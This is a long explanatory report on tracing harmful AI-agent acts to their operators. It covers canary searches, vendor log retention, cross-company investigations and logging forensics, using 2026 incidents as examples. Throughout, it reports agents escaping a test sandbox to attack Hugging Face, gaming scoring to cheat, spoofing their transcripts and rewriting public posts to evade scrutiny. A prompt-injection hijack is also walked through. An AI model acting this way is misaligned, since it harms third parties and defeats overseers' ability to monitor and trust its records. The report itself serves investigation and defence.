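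Semantic searches could require much more storage. The chat detector uses 6,656 numbers for every token. At two bytes each, these numbers would take up about 133 megabytes for a session of 10,000 tokens and 133 terabytes for a million such sessions. A vendor could save this space by keeping only the text and classifying it when a request arrives, but it would then have to run the classifier on every session in the window.

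### A small follow-up

*Who Owns This Agent?* has attracted some attention since it appeared in May 2026. The blogger Crosley uses it to argue that every action by an agent should be traceable to an account and to someone who can answer for it. Crosley endorses the paper's aim but does not test its method. No vendor seems to have announced that it accepts canary requests.

*Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks* did test one part of the protocol, the choice of k and m. It used 200 artificial chats with canaries, 200 without, and a detector that simply looked for keywords. After paraphrasing, the results were:

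| Habits planted (k) | Matches required (m) | Right sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 93% | 14% |
| 2 | 2 | 47.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 2 | 78.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 32% | 0% |

Planting a third habit while still requiring only two raised detection by 31 percentage points. Nearly all of this increase is what we would expect if each habit were detected independently. If the vendor finds both of two habits in 47.5% of sessions, it finds each one in about 69%, and should find at least two of three in 77%. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the planted habits survived this wrapper independently of each other, although the same assumption failed badly for accidental matches in the forum threads.

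The absence of false matches in 200 sessions does not rule out a true rate of about 1%. In the follow-up, all exact strings survived paraphrasing, compared with 20% in the original study. Both wrappers had instructions to preserve reference codes, so survival may depend largely on how well each wrapper follows instructions.

### Do vendors keep the text?

The provider can run a search only if it has kept the text of the session, not just the account and time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. That is long enough if an authority plants a canary and asks promptly, but it may be too short if the authority wants to search for something the victim wrote months ago.

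Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or responses after processing a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI would still know who these customers were, but it would have no text to search. Criminals are unlikely to qualify for the arrangement, but a thief who stole a qualifying company's key would probably benefit from it.

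Data retention policies changed several times in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days. It can keep them longer for a safety investigation or a legal obligation. In August, OpenAI instead began testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests but sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed away from its requirement two weeks later, after business customers objected. Anthropic's new safeguards will eventually give those customers the privacy of zero retention.

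The authority may also ask the wrong company to search for the marker. Customers can use several developers' models through Amazon's Bedrock service, where retention depends on the model and on settings the customer can change. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which AWS may keep text for safety purposes but the model's developer never receives it. The developer would then find nothing, even if AWS had the whole session.

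A vendor might be able to identify the account without stored text if the authority registered a canary before planting it. The vendor would check prompts for the string as they arrived and save only the matching account. This would suit lexical canaries better than semantic ones, and the vendor would have to monitor every customer's prompts for as long as the canary was in place.

Even a complete log identifies only the account that made the model calls. If the agent's operator buys access through a reseller, that account is the reseller's. There is no vendor to ask when the model is self-hosted.

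### Who may ask, and what happens to innocent customers?

Under the protocol, only registered authorities could send requests, and each request would be logged. These rules would limit the number of searches and stop private individuals from using canaries to unmask people they dislike, but they wouldn't prevent abuse by an authority. A government could, for example, put a canary on an opposition newspaper's website and ask which accounts' agents had read it. The vendor would have to recognise that request as improper and refuse it.

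When a session matches, the researchers want the vendor's staff to review a short list of candidates before the vendor closes any account or discloses any name. Staff could clear many innocent customers by comparing the model's answers with the messages the victim received. But they would have to read those customers' sessions, which might contain medical questions or company secrets.

The protocol also assumes that the vendor searches honestly and doesn't warn the operator. The researchers think a vendor caught cheating would suffer severe legal and reputational damage. But the vendor can also be the operator, as OpenAI was on the German wiki. It would then be searching for evidence against itself.

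*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft technical standard, defines a common format for signed records of what an agent read, wrote and did. An outsider could use the signature to check that nobody had altered a session after it was signed, but could not tell from it whether the vendor had left a matching session out of its answer.

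## How do victims, vendors and authorities join their records?

In the Hugging Face intrusion, stolen credentials connected the victim's investigation to OpenAI's, much as a planted marker would have. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its own agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after an attacker it could not identify. Until OpenAI made contact, the two companies had been investigating the same agents separately.

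### What Hugging Face saw

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, these agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

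The company could tell that software was running the attack, because thousands of actions came from many short-lived computing environments. But it did not know which language model was choosing the actions, or whether a vendor hosted that model. It therefore had no obvious vendor to ask, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Most of the leads in Hugging Face's log pointed to other people. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents logged in with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They also sent some of their traffic through a container, an isolated software environment, belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They passed commands to the hacked machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Anyone who traced only the credentials or the container would have blamed a careless user or Modal's customer.

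### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier. It was testing agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, using ExploitGym, which measures how well models exploit software flaws. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

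Artifactory then crashed on 4 July, and staff investigating the crash found that somebody had gained administrator access. They took Artifactory offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident-response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

OpenAI therefore had the opposite problem to Hugging Face. It knew whose agents were misbehaving on its network, but not what they did outside it. On 17 July, it even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

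An alert on 19 July about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had been keeping in a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included the Hugging Face credentials, although this alert did not mention Hugging Face either.

### How the two investigations met

When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, the companies found that their records had three things in common:

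| Shared trace | In OpenAI's records | In Hugging Face's records | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Among the agents' stored files | Two that the company had already replaced | Two attackers had stolen the same credentials |
| The Organization 1 account | The agents' storage | In its investigation of the attack | Its password was exposed online, so others could have used it |
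| The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server | OpenAI's own server | In its investigation of the attack | An attacker had broken into OpenAI as well |

The credentials made a connection possible, and the other two traces made coincidence very unlikely. The server name was especially helpful because it belonged to OpenAI. But it could not show by itself whether OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face or an intruder had used OpenAI's server. OpenAI could tell which had happened from its records of the agents' runs. The next day, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the intrusion to its own models.

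Hugging Face's public disclosure did not include the server name or the Organization 1 account. If it had, OpenAI might have recognised its server four days earlier. Victims often share such details only in private, to avoid alerting the attacker. But they can share them privately only with organisations they already suspect or trust, and Hugging Face had no particular reason to suspect OpenAI.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

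Most of the evidence for OpenAI's account is in its own records. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining some of those records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results.

The team received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board. Around 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face had seen a single "agent system", but OpenAI's records showed which session had done what. About 95% of the agents were running an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

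To check that these were the right transcripts, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. From this sample, METR estimates that the agents in the dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed the times and tested its method on 20 actions for which OpenAI could supply the exact time.

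Access to the agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI correctly named the operator on 21 July, but its first announcement gave an incomplete account of the motive, describing the models as trying to get the test's solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that many of them believed were impossible.

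The investigation had several limits:

- **Scope.** OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Earlier message boards, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response were all excluded.
- **Missing data.** METR thinks it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and some agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter it, though METR thinks significant changes are unlikely.
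- **Redaction.** OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. One removal that it does note concerns how the research model was trained and used.
- **AI analysts.** There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These analysts missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

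METR did not notice its AI analysts lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It also acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

These problems matter more for claims about particular agents than for identifying who ran them. The transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests and recorded the attack as it happened. They also indicate that the agents lost access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face reported cutting them off. Because two separate companies kept these records, the match is stronger evidence than anything in the transcripts alone.

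### The Medicare statistics portal

During an internal test, an OpenAI agent had to research medical spending. After failing to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, had not noticed anything when OpenAI told it about this almost three months later.

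Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges documents tabled in parliament into a timeline, which puts the access between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister gave the date as 18 June. Both dates can be right, because it was still the evening of 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many servers use for their logs. An investigator who confused the two time zones could search the wrong day's logs.

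OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 35 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

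OpenAI told ABC News that it had been checking the facts before it notified the government (*'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI should have come forward sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email (*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Information Age, 2026).

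### Was it a hack?

OpenAI's admission settled who had run the agent, but people still disagreed about what the agent had done. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had got around repeated blocks and accessed non-public files without authorisation. Two days later, Martin (2026) offered a more innocent explanation in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, an article in the news outlet The Record.

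Martin examined old copies of the portal's code in a web archive. The code sent people who wanted Medicare statistics to a guest entrance that required no password, so the agent may have gone where the website directed it. The same code listed what may have been the "internal file names" that the agent had supposedly obtained. The files it had written to the server could also have been harmless, because the portal saved a temporary image whenever a visitor asked for a chart.

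OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which became public later, gives a more serious account, describing actions that a visitor asking for a chart would not take deliberately. According to the email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back.

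The two accounts are partly compatible. The agent may have come in through the guest entrance and then sent instructions that the portal should have refused. The email is much better evidence of what happened next than the archived code, which shows only what a visitor could have done. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate. Services Australia's tests partly support OpenAI's account. They confirmed that a vulnerability existed, but not that the agent had used it as OpenAI described.

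When Martin wrote, neither side had released the agent's activity logs. An outside expert who could compare the agent's requests with the server's responses could probably settle the matter quickly. Whether to call it a "hack" would still depend partly on whether the word covers misuse of a public page.

### When an agent edits the evidence

Logs can settle such a dispute only if nobody has altered them, and an agent may be able to alter them itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an example on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through the Tor network.

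AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off some of the models' safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When the code drew public suspicion, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

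Another agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them, so an investigator could not assume that each account belonged to a single session. If one GitHub account was active on three days, three different agents might have controlled it, and the investigator would have to compare each post with the records of each run. AISI could do this because it had run all the agents. From its own records, GitHub would have had no way to know that the account's user had changed.

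The law firm Lowenstein argues that independent records mattered here because the agent could rewrite its own public posts. It advises companies to consider whether an agent needs permission to edit systems investigators may later rely on and, if it does, to keep a separate, unchangeable log.

One way to make changes detectable is to chain the entries together. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. The logging program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

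hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If an agent changes the third of 100 entries, the third hash and all 97 after it will no longer match. An agent that controls the logging program could recompute them all, so the operator needs to send the latest hash to a separate system at regular intervals. The agent could still add false entries, but it could not rewrite the old ones without detection.

An unchangeable log can still contain false information. Some of OpenAI's agents found a way to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The examples were obvious small tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The information was already false when the system recorded it, and nobody edited the transcripts afterwards.

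The best protection against a false record is a second one that the agent cannot access, such as a log kept by the victim or by a separate network device. If a transcript shows the agent idle while the victim's server logs 500 requests from it, one of the two records is wrong. Investigators therefore have good reason to collect the victim's log even when the operator has confessed.

### Legal routes from an account to a name

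OpenAI and AISI disclosed what their own agents had done. A vendor whose customer is responsible is in a different position, because it has to protect the customer's privacy and may not want to help. In the United States, where many of the vendors are based, there are several ways to get from an account to a name:

| Route | Who can use it | What it can produce | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
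| Voluntary disclosure | Anyone can ask | Whatever the company may lawfully share | The company can refuse, and the law restricts what it may share |
| Preservation request | Government authorities | A copy that the company must keep, initially for 90 days | The authority sees nothing until it gets a further order |
| Subpoena | Prosecutors and parties to a lawsuit | Typically a name, address, payment details, and login times and addresses | Usually no prompts or answers |
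| Search warrant | Police and prosecutors, with a judge's approval | Prompts, answers and files | Requires good grounds to expect evidence of a crime |
| Suit against unnamed defendants | A victim | Permission to subpoena companies for the name | Slow and expensive |
| Request to another country | Usually government authorities | Records held abroad | Can take months |

Congress wrote the main US rules on stored communications in 1986, with email and remote computing in mind, so it is not always clear how they apply to AI vendors. The rules let companies give authorities some records without a court order in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but a website outage alone would not qualify.

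A preservation request is often the most urgent step because it keeps records from being deleted while the legal process runs. Suppose the rival shop in the camping example needs two weeks to find a lawyer and file a suit, and the court takes another four to allow a subpoena. After those 42 days, a vendor that keeps prompts for 30 days has deleted them. The vendor would probably still know who owned the account, but not whether the account's agent had been reading the shop's pages. The shop can ask the vendor to keep the records, but a private letter does not bind an outside company the way a government request does.

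The shop would also have to work out which vendor to ask, perhaps by first subpoenaing the hosting company for the developer's name. Microsoft did something similar when it sued unnamed members of Storm-2139, but it had its own investigators and already held half the evidence.

A US warrant made public in October 2025 sought OpenAI's records of the account behind particular ChatGPT prompts, including other conversations and payment details. Federal investigators were looking for the administrator of a website for child sexual abuse material. The suspect had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his harmless prompts. The shared text worked rather like a canary, giving OpenAI something distinctive to search for. But the investigators had already identified a suspect from personal details he revealed in conversation, so the case doesn't show that the prompts alone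 would have been enough.

Joining records is harder across borders. If an agent that uses an American vendor attacks a German company, German police would normally ask the US authorities to obtain the vendor's records. If those records lead to a customer in Vietnam, the police need help from Vietnam too. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send some orders directly to American companies in serious criminal cases, but they may not use these orders to target people in the United States.

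### Will the records still exist?

The incidents of 2026 took very different amounts of time to connect with an operator:

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the operator made the connection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | At most 3 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
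| Three organisations reached by Anthropic's agents | The earliest in April | By 27 July | Up to about 3 months or more |

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Lowenstein, none of the three organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

OpenAI and Anthropic could look back this far because they had kept records of their own tests. If a customer had run the agent that reached the Medicare portal, OpenAI might have deleted the session's text by 19 July under its usual 30-day limit on keeping prompts, more than seven weeks before anyone told Services Australia.

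The victim's records may be close to expiring by the time it learns of the access. Services Australia received OpenAI's email 83 days after the access and read it on the 84th. A log that keeps entries for 90 days, such as the standard event history at AWS, would have deleted the record of the access less than a week later. Lowenstein suggests that companies take one important agent and test whether they could still reconstruct its instructions, credentials and outside contacts after 90 days.

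Courts can order a company to keep records for longer than it normally would. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The order covered a great many people who had nothing to do with the dispute, and OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. OpenAI's obligation to keep saving new conversations ended that September. Keeping every customer's records for longer would also preserve evidence for investigators, but it would raise the same objection.

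Searching old records is also expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI was spending over US$500,000 a day and using around 7,000 specialised processors to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations. Few vendors could afford such a search for an outsider's complaint, so an exact time or a distinctive piece of text is very valuable.

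### Must operators report what their agents did?

After the Medicare case, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety problems such as misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.

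The government announced on 10 November that it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a new regulator, which could penalise AI companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. The review also suggested making it an offence for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so none of this applied to OpenAI in June.

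California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The narrow definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare incident probably would not qualify, as nobody appears to have been hurt. The reporting deadlines in the EU code that OpenAI signed did not cover the agents' posts on the German wiki either.

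A report to a regulator may not reach the victim, who has the rest of the evidence. Services Australia needed the time of the access, the affected pages and a description of what the agent had sent while its own logs still existed. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but in an email to a public inbox, where staff first had to work out whether the warning was genuine. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned to use "all the right channels", and both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Criminals who run agents won't report themselves, so their victims are left with the slower legal routes.

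## Once the operator is found, what can be shown about their part?

Naming an agent's operator does not show what the operator did. They may have ordered the harmful act, known about it and let it continue, or neglected a precaution that would have stopped it. Somebody else may also have taken over the agent, which would make the operator another victim. The best evidence for distinguishing these cases is usually on the machine that ran the agent's program. In MJ Rathbun's case, the files there could have supported or contradicted the anonymous operator's claim that they did not order the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

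### What an agent's machine records

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, which they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux computer and copied the disk before and after each action, such as sending the agent a message or adding a calendar event. Comparing the copies showed which files each action had changed. They read the program's source code to learn where it stores data.

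Nearly all of the useful files are in one hidden folder:

| File or folder | What it holds | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json and its backups | Model, message channels and permissions, now and earlier | What the operator allowed the agent to do |
| SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, HEARTBEAT.md | Personality, limits and recurring tasks | Standing instructions |
| MEMORY.md, USER.md, daily notes | Facts the agent saved about its work and its user | What the agent knew |
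| Session transcripts | Messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results | Who asked for what, and what the agent did |
| "cron" folder | Scheduled tasks and a history of each run | Which actions had no message just before them |
| Runtime logs (in a separate temporary folder) | Technical events, including the start and end of tool calls | Whether the transcript is complete |

The transcripts are the most valuable. An examiner can use them to work backwards from an act:

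1. Find the tool call that carried out the act, and the result with the same identifier, which shows whether it succeeded.
2. Read the agent's recorded reasoning just before the call.
3. Look for what prompted it, such as a user's message, a saved memory, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning.
4. If it was a message, check who sent it. Messages from Telegram, for example, include the sender's name and account number.

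The fourth step can mislead an examiner if an OpenClaw agent has started a temporary helper, called a subagent. The subagent's transcript labels its instructions as coming from a "user", but the main agent sent them, so the examiner has to continue in the main agent's transcript.

The transcript also contains much that the operator may never have seen. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer, without the reasoning and tool calls. A harmful plan in the transcript is therefore poor evidence that the operator knew about it. A reply from the operator that mentions the plan would be much better evidence.

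### Four classes of origin

Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each act into one of four classes: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or its origin is indeterminate. Suppose the developer in the camping example had built her price monitor with OpenClaw, and an examiner found these entries:

| Time | What the files show | Class |
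|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:02 | The developer writes "Check the tent prices every hour", and the agent schedules an hourly task | Directly instructed |
| Friday 16:30 | She writes "Don't miss any price changes this weekend", and the agent changes the interval to ten seconds | Derived from an ambiguous instruction |
| Saturday 03:10 | With no new message, the agent posts a public review calling the rival's website unreliable | Initiated by the agent |
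| Saturday 03:40 | The runtime log records a command that is missing from the transcript | Indeterminate |

The hourly checks after Monday morning had no message just before them, but the developer had asked for them. An examiner who treated every act without a message just before it as the agent's own idea would overstate the agent's independence.

Friday's change caused the flood of requests, but the class alone doesn't show how much the developer was to blame. If the agent replied that it would now check every ten seconds and she answered "great", she approved the change. If the agent told her nothing, she may only have been careless. Saturday's review could also belong in a different class if the agent's memory contained an old instruction from her to criticise competitors whenever possible.

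The missing command might mean that somebody edited the transcript. The runtime log is the only trace of that command, and OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it next starts up. Restarting the agent to see how it works could destroy the evidence, so an examiner has to copy the disk first. Deleted sessions are easier to recover, because OpenClaw only renames their transcripts.

It can also be unclear who wrote an agent's standing instructions, since both the developer and the agent can edit SOUL.md. The transcript records changes the agent makes with its own tools, but not changes a person makes in a text editor. If no transcript shows the agent adding a particular line, the developer or an intruder probably added it, unless the relevant transcript is missing.

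### What the OpenClaw study could not recover

Gruber and Hilgert tested one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, with a set of typical actions. They examined only the disk, not working memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the traces last. They compared their categories of evidence with published studies of two other AI systems but did not examine those systems. They also did not measure how often examiners would assign an act to the right class, so the four classes are a sensible way to describe acts, but their error rate is unknown.

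Some evidence is unavailable to the examiner. OpenClaw does not keep the exact text the model received before it chose an action, and the memory files may have changed since. Companies such as Anthropic and Google provide summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. Even the full reasoning may omit what influenced the model. The examiner can report that the agent's reasoning mentioned the developer's Friday message, but not that the message was the only cause.

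Repeating the request may not show how the agent handled it the first time either. When the researchers asked for a reminder under the same conditions, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, although the program's ordinary files, such as its settings and credentials, were consistent between runs. Showing that an agent can misread an instruction therefore doesn't establish that it did so in a particular case.

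### Was the agent hijacked?

None of the four classes quite fits a hijacked agent, one that follows a stranger's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the agent reads, and the agent treats them as part of its task. Those instructions came from neither the operator nor the agent, so an examiner would do better to record hijacking as a separate class.

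*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such instructions afterwards. In its example, a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a GitHub repository, but the download page contains hidden instructions. While continuing with the user's task, the agent also registers an attacker's login key, reads emails, checks the GitHub account and clears its own memory. Clearing the memory attracts attention, but the new key is more dangerous because the attacker can keep using it.

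AgentTracer starts from the suspicious act and finds the user's closest earlier request. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to connect each tool call to the information that prompted it. Then it checks whether the action, its target and its limits fit what the user asked for. Tracing the mismatched calls back through the log leads to the page. Older methods that follow data from one tool to another can miss steps such as clearing the memory, because that step uses no data from the earlier calls.

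The researchers mixed logs of successful attacks with 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94% of cases, AgentTracer found where the malicious instruction had entered, and about 94% of the steps it attributed to the attacks were part of them. These figures are encouraging for finding known attacks, but they don't measure how often the method would blame a web page for something the operator wanted. An investigator needs to know that error rate when a suspect claims their agent was hijacked.

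The method also assumes that nobody has altered the logs. That assumption is reasonable when a company investigates an attack on its own agent, but less so when the company is the suspect. An operator could write the malicious page itself and send the agent to it. The investigator would want to know who controlled the page, whether it existed before the incident, and whether it affected anyone else's agents.

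Proof that someone hijacked the agent may not clear the operator completely. For example, if the agent only needed to read public prices, the operator had no good reason to let it register login keys. The settings and their backups can show when the agent received that permission.

### Many agents from several organisations

Both methods become harder to use when several organisations' agents work together. Suppose the camping retailer's agent can order price reports from three data companies. If one company's agent is blocked, another takes over. One of the agents floods the rival shop's website, and each company truthfully says that stopping its own agent would not have prevented the flood.

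*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) calls it attribution laundering when somebody tries to avoid blame by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single one seems necessary. The paper also objects that "the record is produced by the suspects", since each company logs its own agent and could omit or invent entries. The agents may also give misleading reasons for what they do, and agents in an earlier case had already altered public posts. *HANSARD* therefore treats an agent's account of its own reasoning as something to explain, not as testimony about the cause.

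As a remedy, it proposes placing independent recording programs, which it calls witnesses, at the points where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each witness numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. The companies would regularly publish hashes of their logs, which would commit them to the contents without revealing what was recorded. They would disclose the logs themselves only under legal process.

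To look for causes, investigators would replay the recorded events many times, leaving out one agent or a group. Let v be the amount by which this reduces the chance of harm. HANSARD compares the effect of removing every agent with the sum of the effects of removing each one separately:

ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(all agents)

For the three data companies, removing all the agents prevents the flood, so v(all agents) is 1. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so each individual effect is 0 and ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the three agents had worked in sequence, with each one essential, each individual effect would be 1 and ρ would be (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 means that the combination produced the harm even though no single agent was necessary.

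Investigators can still identify the agent that sent the requests as a cause by using a second test. They replay the event without that agent while keeping the other two idle, as they actually were, and the flood doesn't happen.

A high ρ is not evidence of bad intent, because engineers often provide backup agents to keep a service reliable. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that such a setup looks the same as one made in bad faith. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know why the retailer chose three suppliers, perhaps from contracts or staff messages.

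HANSARD also limits what investigators may conclude from each grade of evidence:

| Grade | Evidence | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the logs | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that no entry has changed or disappeared | What the record contains |
| E2 | The same, plus replays that support a cause | What caused the harm |
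| E3 | The same, plus independent witnesses in separately controlled systems | Which person or organisation was behind it |

Under this rule, a system without sealed recording, such as an ordinary OpenClaw installation, can never get beyond E0, however careful the later investigation. The rule would also have prevented investigators from naming OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, despite OpenAI's admission and matching records at both companies. It is too strict to apply generally, because an admission against one's own interest can be better evidence than a sealed log. It makes more sense when the only evidence is a log that one of the suspects kept.

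Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system" and report no experiments. They have not established when a replay is valid, and replay may be impossible if a vendor has changed the model since the incident. They also don't know what value of ρ should cause concern or whether companies could afford to record so much. An agent that acted through an unmonitored channel would leave no gap in the numbering.

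### When the account holder is not the wrongdoer

Courts have already had to decide whether an account holder can be presumed to have done what was done through the account. In 2018, a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, considered a copyright claim against Thomas Gonzales. A film company had traced illegal sharing of its film to an internet address registered to him. According to Stanford's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), the court upheld the dismissal because being the subscriber did not by itself make it reasonable to infer that he was the infringer. Identifying the subscriber "solves only part of the puzzle", the court said, as quoted in Nevada Lawyer (2019), because several people and devices can share a connection.

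The same reasoning could help a company whose API key appears in a vendor's log, especially if a whole team shared the key. But a court might infer more from a key than from a home internet connection, because people share connections on purpose and are supposed to keep keys secret. The decision also concerned what a copyright plaintiff must allege, so it does not prevent a victim from using an address or account alongside other evidence.

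### Who acts when an agent acts?

The Ninth Circuit addressed AI agents directly on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon had obtained an order to stop this under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court lifted the order because the assistant was "a tool, not a person", and the users, rather than Perplexity, were probably the ones accessing Amazon's computers. The court left this ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

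This supports looking for the person who gave the agent its task, but the decision is narrow. It was a preliminary ruling about the word "access". The court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, including for civil wrongs. Since the users had asked the assistant to shop, the court did not have to decide who gains access when an agent enters a system nobody told it to enter. That would be a harder case, because the hacking law requires intent.

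The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, thinks the ruling gives courts reason to examine how much the software's supplier helps. The supplier could legally become the one who acts if it helps enough, but the court did not define how much is enough.

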